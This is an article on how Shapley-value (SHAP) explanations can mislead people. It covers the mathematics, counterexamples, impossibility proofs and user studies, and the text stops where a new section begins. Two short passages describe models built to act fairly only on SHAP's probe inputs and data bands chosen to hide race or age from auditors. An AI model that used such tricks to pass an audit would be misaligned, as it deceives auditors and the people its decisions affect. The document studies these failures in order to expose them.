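# Experimental evidence that Shapley-value explanations can mislead human decision-makers

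## Shapley explanations and the ways they can mislead

A Shapley-value explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's features, which are inputs such as a person's age or the amount of a payment. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule for this division in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The best-known software for applying the rule to models is SHAP, which implements the method that Lundberg and Lee set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). People now use these explanations when they decide whether to block a payment, treat a patient or offer help to a jobseeker.

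A prediction alone gives a decision-maker little basis for disagreeing with it. If a fraud model gives a payment a risk score of 60, the analyst can accept or reject the score but can't see what produced it. An attribution score, the number that an explanation method gives to one feature as its share of the prediction, should help. If most of the 60 comes from the payment having gone abroad, and the analyst knows that the customer moved abroad last month, she has a reason to overrule the model. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, built a review screen based on professional fraud tools. It shows the model's score and percentile, a bar chart of attribution scores, and short "reason codes" that put the same scores into words. The analyst then marks the case as risk or no risk.

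### Shapley's formula

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company. Each day some of the employees turn up, and the profit depends on who is there. To work out what one employee deserves, Shapley compared the profit with and without that employee for every possible group of colleagues, and took a weighted average of the differences. In a model, the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. With *d* features in all, the score of feature *i* is

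$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of features, *S* runs over every group of features that leaves *i* out, and |*S*| is the size of the group. The value function *v* defines what counts as the model's output when only some features are known. The term in square brackets is the amount that *i* adds when it joins *S*. The fraction in front is the weight, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i* if the features arrive one at a time in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a feature adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

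An invented fraud model has two features, payment size (A) and account age (B). Its output is 10 when neither feature is known, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. The features can be added in only two orders, A then B or B then A.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B first, then A | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

So A gets 30 and B gets 20, which add up to the rise of 50 from 10 to 60. The table also shows that A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10, which together would bring the risk to only 40. The other 20 comes from the combination of a large payment and a new account, and the formula splits it equally between A and B. An analyst who sees only the scores of 30 and 20 cannot tell that part of each comes from the combination.

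Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total. Two features that add the same amount to every group must get equal scores, and a feature that never adds anything must get zero. If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Lundberg and Lee proved a matching result for explanations of models, and much of SHAP's appeal rests on it. But these conditions all concern the value function *v*, which the proof takes as given. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) objected that people define *v* in many different ways and get very different scores, which in their view makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

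### What the model outputs when a feature is missing

A company can look up what it earned on a day when half the staff stayed at home, but a fraud model normally can't produce an output unless every field has a value. Someone therefore has to decide what to put in the fields treated as unknown, and there are three common ways to do it.

The simplest way to fill in the missing fields is with a fixed baseline, which takes their values from one reference case, such as all zeros or the average customer. This is easy to compute, but the choice of reference can be arbitrary and the scores depend on it heavily. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets a score of zero if the model codes male as 0, but −10 if an otherwise equivalent model codes male as 1. Sarpong and Commey use a smaller example,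 a model that multiplies two features together, with both features equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets a score of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because the first already equals its reference value. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare the same prediction with different baselines.

A marginal value function fills in the missing features with values from real records in the data, regardless of the known features. The software runs the model on many of these mixtures and averages the outputs. Some papers call the result an interventional Shapley value. A conditional value function also averages over the data, but uses only values consistent with the known features. If the known feature is a body weight of 50 kilograms, the marginal version may combine it with the body mass index of a very heavy person, while the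 conditional version will not.

The choice between the marginal and conditional functions can change which features appear to matter. Suppose that the fraud model uses only A, and that in the data B is always equal to A. The value is 60 when A is known and 10 when nothing is known. Under the marginal function, knowing only B leaves the value at 10, so A gets 50 and B gets 0. Under the conditional function, knowing B is enough to work out A, so B alone raises the value to 60 and each feature gets 25, even though the model never uses B. Chen and colleagues report the same effect in a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional scores still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

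Researchers don't agree on which version is right. Chen and colleagues defend marginal scores for finding out what the model computes and conditional scores for finding out what information it draws on. A lender might use conditional scores, for example, to check whether a model picks up a protected characteristic through features correlated with it. The drawback of marginal scores is that they test the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur in practice.

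### From formula to bar chart

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with the conditional function, but because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they also offered two approximations. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of fixing height at 5.879 feet, which may leave hardly anyone in the data to average over. The first approximation assumes that the features are independent, which turns the conditional function into the marginal one. The second also assumes that the model is linear, which turns the function into a fixed baseline at the average.

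The other difficulty is the number of groups. A model with *d* features has 2 to the power *d* of them, which is more than a million for 20 features, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond that point. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, therefore samples some of the groups and fits a weighted regression to the results. Its scores are then subject to sampling error as well as the choice of value function. Tree SHAP avoids the sampling for models made of decision trees, because their structure permits a fast exact calculation, but its value function still depends on a setting. According to the SHAP documentation, the default is the marginal approach if the user supplies a background dataset, and otherwise an approach that follows the paths of the training data through the trees. Two people can therefore get different scores for the same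 prediction of the same model because only one of them supplied a background dataset.

Decision-makers usually see the final explanation as a bar chart. SHAP's *waterfall plot* starts at the bottom with the model's average output over the background data. Going up the chart, red bars raise the output and blue bars lower it, until the top reaches the prediction for this case. SHAP sorts the bars by size and, when there are more features than rows in the chart, combines the smallest. The units can mislead newcomers. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a widely used tree method, the bars by default show log-odds, a scale on which equal steps do not mean equal changes in probability. A bar of +1 raises a probability of 50% to about 73%, but a probability of 2% only to about 5%.

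### What a score leaves out

A SHAP score describes a feature's contribution to a model's output relative to some background, not the feature's causal effect in the world. The SHAP project hosts a warning about this, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. They simulated a subscription business, so that they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict which customers would renew.

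In a simulation by Dillon and colleagues, SHAP scores linked reporting more bugs to a higher chance of renewal, although reporting a bug had no effect and running into bugs made renewal less likely. The scores were positive because people who need the product use it more, hit more bugs, report them and renew. Discounts slightly helped but got negative scores because the sales staff had given the biggest ones to customers who were likely to leave. Advertising had no effect but got a positive score, which Dillon and colleagues consider more dangerous than the bug result because nobody would find it odd. The model was still useful for forecasting, and for one feature, the state of the economy, the scores matched the true effect because that feature was independent of the others.

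A score also doesn't measure how much the prediction would move if the feature changed. In the fraud example, A has a score of 30, but removing A from the full case lowers the risk from 60 to 20, a drop of 40. Even the direction of the change can differ from what the score suggests. To test SHAP against intuition, Lundberg and Lee used a made-up sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For someone with both, Shapley's formula gives each symptom +1. A reader might take this to mean that losing the cough would lower the sickness score, but it would raise it from 2 to 5.

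Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit in this example and 52 people to divide it in a second one, about three men who share a prize. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. This is decent evidence that the rule matches how people share out credit in a situation they fully understand. The participants did not use the scores to make any decisions, so the study does not show whether the scores help people decide well.

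### Three ways of misleading

An explanation can lead a decision-maker astray in at least three ways, which call for different evidence.

An *inaccurate score* misstates what a feature does in the model. Sampling error can cause this, but so can the definition of Shapley values. *Explainability is Not a Game* gives examples of small classifiers where even exact scores rank features that have no influence on the prediction above the feature that determines it.

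A *misread score* is correct by its own definition, but the reader draws a false conclusion from it. The manager who concludes from the subscription model that bugs keep customers loyal has misread a score that describes the model correctly. The distinction between inaccurate and misread scores is not always sharp. The conditional score of 25 for the unused feature B correctly describes the information B carries but not what the model computes, so whether the score is inaccurate or misread depends largely on what the screen's designers told the reader it means.

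*Unearned confidence* is a rise in a person's confidence without a matching rise in the accuracy of their decisions. It can occur even when the Shapley scores are accurate and the person understands them. In the 3,735 case reviews that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected, several versions of the Shapley score made reviewers more confident in their decisions, but none reliably made those decisions more accurate.

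Mathematical analysis can establish the first of these without human subjects. Establishing the other two requires observing people as they work, and the choice of what to measure matters a good deal.

### What experiments measure

In a typical experiment, people work through cases for which the researchers know the right answer, and see a model's prediction for each. *Decision accuracy* is the share of their decisions that are right. *Agreement* is the share that match the model's prediction. *Overreliance* means following the model when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Confidence* is usually a rating that people give their own decisions. In *forward simulation*, people instead look at an input and try to predict the model's output.

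One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. In an invented example, a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, a reviewer follows it on 64 of the 80 cases it gets right and 10 of the 20 it gets wrong, making 74 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows it on 76 of the 80 and 16 of the 20, making 80 correct decisions. Her accuracy rises by six points, but her overreliance rises from 50% to 80% of the model's errors, and she now does only as well as the model alone. If the reviewer's purpose is to catch the model's mistakes, the explanations have made her worse at it.

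Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people tell good advice from bad. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, thirteen reported overreliance and eight asked about confidence. In twenty, people decided first on their own and then again after seeing the advice. The first answer is useful because a person who agrees with a correct prediction may already have known the answer. By comparing the two answers, researchers can count how often people drop a wrong answer for correct advice and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice.

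The reviewers excluded studies that looked only at measures like accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider literature probably measures less than the included studies do. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The review lists feature-based explanations, the family that includes SHAP, among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, but it cites only two studies for this.

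Whatever the measure, the comparison needs a *prediction-only control*, a group that sees the model's prediction but no explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which people judged from photographs whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a threshold. Those with no AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only the AI's recommendations 68%, and those who saw recommendations with explanations 74%. Without the recommendation-only group, the whole 28-point improvement could have been credited to the explanations, when they accounted for about 6 points and the predictions for the other 22. But this control cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. For that, researchers need a placebo explanation, which looks like a real explanation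 but carries no information about the model.

Many evaluations measure people's trust in the system, or their performance on a proxy task such as forward simulation, instead of the decisions they make with it. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether these substitutes give the same results as real decisions. Their simulated AI explained its verdicts either by showing four similar plates of food or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, people predicted the AI's verdict with 64% accuracy under both styles. They trusted the version that showed similar plates more, and 62% said they would rather work with it.

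Then a separate group of people made the fat judgement themselves, with the AI's recommendation in front of them. The preference reversed, with 65% putting more trust in the version that listed ingredients and 63% preferring it overall. But when the advice was wrong, people got only 48% of cases right with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar plates. When the advice was right, they did about equally well with both. So the proxy task did not reveal a 15-point difference in how well people resisted bad advice, and choosing a design by its trust ratings would have meant choosing the wrong one.

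The explanations were not SHAP scores, and the control groups were small (18 and 19 people). But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. In a later review, Raees and Papangelis came to a similar view of trust ratings, which can be high simply because a system tends to agree with its user. Buçinca and colleagues also give a plausible reason why the proxy task went wrong. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's verdict from it, but they can make a real decision after only glancing at it. When the researchers asked 11 more people to think aloud while making the real decisions, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task.

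## Proofs that exact Shapley scores can rank features wrongly

If a model is small enough, researchers can compute its Shapley scores exactly and compare them with everything the model does. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have published a series of such comparisons since 2023. They found models whose exact scores rank a feature that cannot affect the prediction above the feature that decides it.

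### A decisive feature with a score of zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives one of the simplest examples. The model takes two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and outputs a number.

| | *x*₂ = 0 | *x*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The value function averages the output over the unknown features, treating every combination of their values as equally likely. If neither feature is known, the value is 3/4, the average of all four outputs. If only *x*₁ = 1 is known, the value is 1, because the output is 1 whatever *x*₂ is. If only *x*₂ = 1 is known, the output could be 1 or 3/2, so the value is 5/4. If both features are known, the value is 1.

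| Order | *x*₁ adds | *x*₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ first, then *x*₂ | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| *x*₂ first, then *x*₁ | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

So *x*₁ scores 0 and *x*₂ scores 1/4. They add up, as they should, to the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 3/4. But dropping only *x*₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, while dropping only *x*₁ to 0 raises it to 3/2. *x*₁ still scores 0 because it raises the value by 1/4 in one order and lowers it by 1/4 in the other, and the two cancel.

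Suppose the output is a risk score, and an analyst suspects a typing error in one of the two fields but has time to check only one. If she trusts the attribution scores, she will check *x*₂, where correcting an error would leave the risk at 1. If the error is in *x*₁, the true risk is 3/2 and she will miss it. A customer who trusted the scores and wanted a different result would likewise change *x*₂ and get the same output.

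The choice between marginal and conditional value functions doesn't affect these scores, because the two functions are the same when features are independent. Using a fixed baseline changes the scores but doesn't reliably improve them. With (0, 1) as the baseline, *x*₁ gets −1/2 and *x*₂ gets 0, which matches what the features do. With (0, 0), *x*₁ gets 1/2 and *x*₂ gets 1, so the order is wrong again.

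### Relevant and irrelevant features

Calling a ranking wrong requires another standard of importance, and Létoffé and colleagues take theirs from logic. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values in the case guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. For the case (1, 1), the only abductive explanation is the set containing just *x*₁. The pair *x*₁ and *x*₂ also guarantees the output, but it doesn't qualify because *x*₂ is unnecessary. When outputs are continuous, the set must guarantee that the output stays within a chosen distance of the original.

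A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that irrelevance is a demanding condition. An irrelevant feature is not part of any irreducible reason for the prediction. It is also not part of any irreducible way of changing the prediction, because the same features appear in both. A feature's relevance can differ from case to case. In the two-feature model, *x*₂ is irrelevant at (1, 1) but matters a great deal when *x*₁ = 0.

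A feature can be relevant even when changing it alone would not change the output. One example is a model that outputs *x*₂ when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₃ when *x*₁ = 0, at a case where all three features are 1. Changing *x*₁ alone does nothing, because the model then outputs *x*₃, which is also 1. But *x*₁ is still relevant, because fixing *x*₁ and *x*₂ together guarantees the prediction and fixing either one alone does not. Its Shapley score is 0, which Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, count as a failure of the score. Someone who only wanted to know what would happen if *x*₁ changed might accept the zero. Cases like the two-feature model are stronger evidence against Shapley scores, because the feature with a score of 0 can change the output by itself and the other feature can't.

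### Are the class labels to blame?

An earlier example, from *Explainability is Not a Game*, uses a classifier that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student at a small college will take up. Its three features are honours status, household type (urban or non-urban) and field of study (humanities, arts or sciences). The classifier predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four if they study arts and come from a non-urban household, seven if they study arts and come from an urban one, and none if they study humanities or sciences.

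For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, the model predicts 1. Honours status alone guarantees that prediction, so it is the only relevant feature. Yet it scores 0, while the urban household scores 0.083 and the field of study scores −0.5. If the predictions for arts students without honours change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, the scores become about 0.28 for honours, 0.03 for household and −0.22 for field. Honours status now ranks highest, although the model's predictions for honours students and science students have not changed.

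An obvious objection to this example is that the classes of a classifier are often just names. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 stood for four diagnoses, their average would mean nothing, and renumbering them could produce almost any ranking of the features. People who use SHAP on a classifier normally explain a probability or log-odds instead. In the college story the classes are counts of activities, which avoids part of the problem, but a critic could still say that the flaw is treating labels as quantities.

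The two-feature model avoids this objection because it is a regression model, so its outputs are already quantities. Since its yes-or-no inputs and sudden jumps might still be to blame, Létoffé and colleagues also give a version in which both features can take any value from −1/2 to 3/2. The output equals *x*₁ whenever *x*₁ is at least 1/2. Below that, it is *x*₂ − 2 if *x*₂ is under 1/2 and *x*₂ + 1 otherwise. At (1, 1), *x*₁ scores 0 and *x*₂ scores 1/2, although changing *x*₂ alone has no effect on the output.

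That model's output still jumps, so they also constructed a Lipschitz-continuous one, whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. When *x*₁ = 1, its output is 1 for every value of *x*₂. Even so, *x*₁ scores 0 and *x*₂ scores more than 0. So neither arbitrary labels nor sudden jumps can be the whole cause. These models don't show how often the problem arises, since their designers chose the numbers to produce it.

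### How often the ranking goes wrong

To measure how often such errors occur, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no output. For 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature got a non-zero score in at least one case. This may be harmless, since a tiny score at the bottom of a chart would not mislead anyone. It is worse when an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, which happened in at least one case for 61.72% of the functions, and in about 10% of the just over one million cases overall. In more than 1,500 cases, every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one. In one of these, the irrelevant feature scored −0.17 and the three relevant features each scored 0.12.

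They also trained decision trees on six public benchmark datasets with yes-or-no features, and calculated the exact scores for every possible input.

| Dataset | Features | Cases | Cases where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% |

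Across all six datasets, this comes to 995 of 3,200 cases, or 31%. In one xd6 case, two irrelevant features ranked second and third out of nine, ahead of six relevant ones, so an analyst who looked only at the top three bars would have seen just one relevant feature. Irrelevant features made up most of the top three in 25.8% of the xd6 cases, but in only 1.2% of the 3of9 cases and none of the mof3710 or par5+5 cases.

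These rates are hard to apply to models at a bank or a hospital. The models behind them are tiny, and the calculation gives equal weight to every combination of inputs, while real records cluster in a small part of the possible range. The spread from 3.1% to 59.4% also suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model. Larger models can have the same faults. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva proved that functions with these faults exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three, but the proof doesn't show how common the faults are in models in use.

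In the same six datasets, the SHAP software's feature ranking matched the exact Shapley ranking in only 113 of the 3,200 cases. In more than 70% of cases, it put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order. This measure may overstate the practical damage, because it counts a swap between two nearly equal scores as much as a serious one. Even so, we can't assume that approximate scores avoid the faults of exact ones.

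### One score, many possible models

The college example suggests that the misranking arises because a Shapley score averages over inputs very different from the case at hand. A change in the predictions for other students can therefore reorder the features for this one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Their theorem covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

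Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test. She sees the scores for one case and decides between two hypotheses, for example that a small increase in a feature would raise the model's output or that it would lower it. She has one success rate for models where the output rises and another for models where it falls, and each is her lowest rate across all the models of that kind she might face. She could ignore the scores and toss a coin, which gives rates of one half and one half, or always answer "rises", which gives 1 and 0. The rates add up to 1 in both cases, and for a flexible enough class of models, no method of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

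A model with one feature shows why. Completeness leaves only one possible score, the prediction minus the average prediction. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, use the model

$$f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$$

where *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At *x* = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the score is 2. Now compare the model 2*x*. Its output at *x* = 1 is also 2 and its average is also 0, so its score is 2 as well. Increasing *x* raises the output of 2*x*, but it lowers the output of the curved model, which is already at its peak. A person hoping for a higher result might see a positive score, notice that 1 is above the average value of *x*, and push *x* further up. With the curved model this would backfire.

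The general proof uses the same principle. However the model behaves near the case being explained, one can adjust it further away, where the background data still has some weight, so that the scores stay the same. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this, but linear models are not. With a linear model, a person who knows a feature's value and its average can usually recover its coefficient from the score.

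People draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival, but even a value of exactly zero does not in general establish this.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance, because a worst-case theorem could still leave the scores useful for most models. They used a random family of polynomial models and eight standard datasets, and found that the methods could fail there too. Their alternative is to rerun the model with changed inputs. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether a smaller payment would have a lower risk can enter a smaller payment and run the model again, as many times as she needs.

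*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

### Scores that depend on how people prepare the data

Correlated features also make it unclear what should count as a feature. Kumar and colleagues add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. Under the conditional value function, knowing C is the same as knowing B, so the copy adds no information, but the scores still change.

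In the invented fraud model, payment size (A) scored 30 and account age (B) scored 20. When C, a copy of B, is included, A scores 33.3, and B and C score 8.3 each. Account age now looks much less important, and even the combined score of B and C, 16.7, is below B's old score. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking copy of it, two auditors could reach different figures for the same model just because one counted C as a feature.

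The marginal value function avoids this if the model ignores the copy, but it tests the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs, which makes it open to manipulation. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial mixtures that Kernel SHAP generates. As a result, the explanations made the models look fair.

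Problems remain even when features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, and their values in one case are 10 and 0.1. The output is 1, and each feature gets a Shapley score of one half. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to only 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11. Kumar and colleagues show that the scores are equal for any product of such features, whatever their values.

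The way an analyst records a single feature can change its SHAP ranking. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained a model to predict whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age first, with an absolute score of 0.99. The researchers then grouped ages into 12 bands and replaced each exact age with the middle of its band, without changing the model or the SHAP software. The score shrank to 0.37 and age fell to fifth place. Their intuition is that being 30 may be unusual in a lender's data, while being "under 50" is not.

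In another set of tests, they retrained the model on the banded ages, and age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people. Some of that movement may correctly reflect differences between the retrained model and the original. The tests with an unchanged model are better evidence about the explanations, although rounding a person's age can still change the prediction that SHAP is explaining.

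Hwang and colleagues also showed how a company might exploit this. They searched for age bands that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible while keeping the scores adding up to the model's original decision in most cases. They found such bands for two census datasets, and at least 88% of the explanations met the requirement. Similarly, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero on a public health insurance dataset. An auditor who received only the prepared data would have had little reason to suspect anything.

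### A test inside a language model

The proofs compare scores with models whose behaviour is fully known. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) made a similar comparison in a system too complex to work out by hand. They studied GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, as it processed sentences from film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, to obtain 32,768 internal features. They then trained a small classifier, known as a probe, to tell positive reviews from negative ones using these features, and used SHAP to explain the probe.

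They then intervened in the language model itself, turning up one feature at a time and measuring how much this shifted the model's next-word prediction towards "wonderful" or "awful". For 116 features, they compared the size of the average SHAP score with the size of this effect. The rank correlation was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They found no reliable correlation for direction, meaning which of the two words a feature pushed towards. SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural-network probe. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the real causes.

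The result on direction is weaker than it looks. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the test sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but they correlated only weakly with direction, averaging about 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.10 for the neural network.

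Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect they knew in advance. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the internal features that had changed, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, it scored only 0.52.

SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured the language model, so the comparison does not directly test whether SHAP explains its target correctly. The SHAP scores were exact for the linear probe, but the probe classified only 76% of the reviews correctly. The poor match may therefore come from differences between the probe and the language model. The result also covers only one small model, one layer and one task. It is still evidence against treating a classifier's SHAP scores as a measure of causes in the system that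 the classifier reads.

### The question a Shapley score answers

The main reply to these criticisms is that critics are testing SHAP on a question it was never meant to answer. Kumar and colleagues describe the scores as explaining why the prediction differs from the average prediction. In the two-feature model, the average is 3/4 and the prediction is 1. Cases with *x*₂ = 1 have an average output of 5/4, so *x*₂ = 1 does indicate an above-average output. Learning that *x*₁ = 1 raises the expectation if it comes first and lowers it if it comes second, and the two effects cancel. On this view, zero is a fair summary of *x*₁'s contribution, and the analyst with the typing error is using the score to answer the wrong question.

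The same reply applies to suppressor variables, which *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses as another case where SHAP gives importance to the wrong feature. Suppose that a blood test reading rises with both disease and laboratory temperature. The temperature is unrelated to who is ill, but a good model will use it to correct the reading, and SHAP will give it a score. That score describes the model correctly and misleads only a doctor who takes it to mean that temperature is associated with the disease.

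This is a good defence of the formula, because it means that many of the supposedly inaccurate scores are correct by their own definition but easy to misread. Its strength depends on what "influence" means. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper on the approach by Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. If influence means changing the output in this case, the two-feature model is a counterexample. If it means changing the model's output for any input, the claim holds, since *x*₂ affects the output when *x*₁ = 0. Létoffé and colleagues settle the matter by definition. They call scores misleading whenever an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant feature gets a score of zero, and they propose corrected scores that avoid both errors.

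The defence is less convincing when an analyst is reading the scores from a bar chart. She usually wants to know which field to check or what would change the result, and neither question is about the average. The average may also be a poor point of comparison. Kumar and colleagues observe that there may be no case with the average output, and there is none in the two-feature model, whose average is 3/4 but which never outputs 3/4. But the scores are a reasonable place to start if she wants to know why a customer's risk is higher than usual.

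The proofs do not establish whether real people make the mistakes the critics expect. Huang and Marques-Silva write that attribution based on exact Shapley values "will almost surely mislead human decision makers in some use cases", and *Explainability is Not a Game* warns that people may overlook critical features. These are predictions about behaviour, and none of the work behind them showed participants the scores and recorded what they decided. The analyst who checks the wrong field is hypothetical. A real analyst might skip a field because its score is zero, but she might also know the model well enough to distrust the score, or never look at the chart.

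## How people read attribution scores: interviews, surveys and comprehension tests

Researchers can study whether people misread attribution scores, separately from whether they act on them, by asking what they think the scores mean. People who build models for a living should find the charts easiest to read. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues reported how data scientists coped with SHAP and with a *generalised additive model*, a transparent model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

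### Data scientists and planted errors

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their work. They then planted those problems in census data from 1994 and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. The models learned to associate being 38 with a high income.

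Eleven data scientists explored the data with a tutorial and either SHAP (five people) or the transparent model (six). On average they noticed about 2.5 of the six planted problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They did best when a question was directly about the problem. Ten of the eleven doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today. But only four were suspicious of the spike at 38, and only three noticed that two education features held the same information. Even so, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

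Several participants used the charts to explain away the oddities. One user of the transparent model saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence rating, but both checks used the same corrupted data, so they were bound to agree. This user also reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two participants reacted in the opposite way. One, a SHAP user, realised that they did not understand how the tool calculated the scores, wanted to go back over every answer, and lost faith in the tool.

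Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. They asked respondents to describe what the score axis of each chart represented. The table combines the answers for both tools.

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
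| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the bottom row often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data. The top row probably understates what people knew, since someone who writes only "SHAP value" may understand more than that, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to separate shallow from deep understanding. The errors in the bottom row are harder to excuse, because someone who takes a score of 0.2 for a predicted probability of 20% has misread the chart at a basic level.

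The survey also tested whether people would notice a nonsensical explanation. About half of them saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the researchers found no difference in how reasonable people thought the explanations were, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. One person who saw a rearranged SHAP chart wrote that college education, full-time private work, marriage and white race pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

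SHAP users answered fewer of the chart-reading questions correctly than users of the transparent model, felt less sure of their understanding and found the work more demanding. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of this, although the models were about equally accurate. Across the survey, people who felt surer that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. People with more machine-learning experience were somewhat more sceptical of the explanations and the models, but these correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27).

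### Learning a model from single cases
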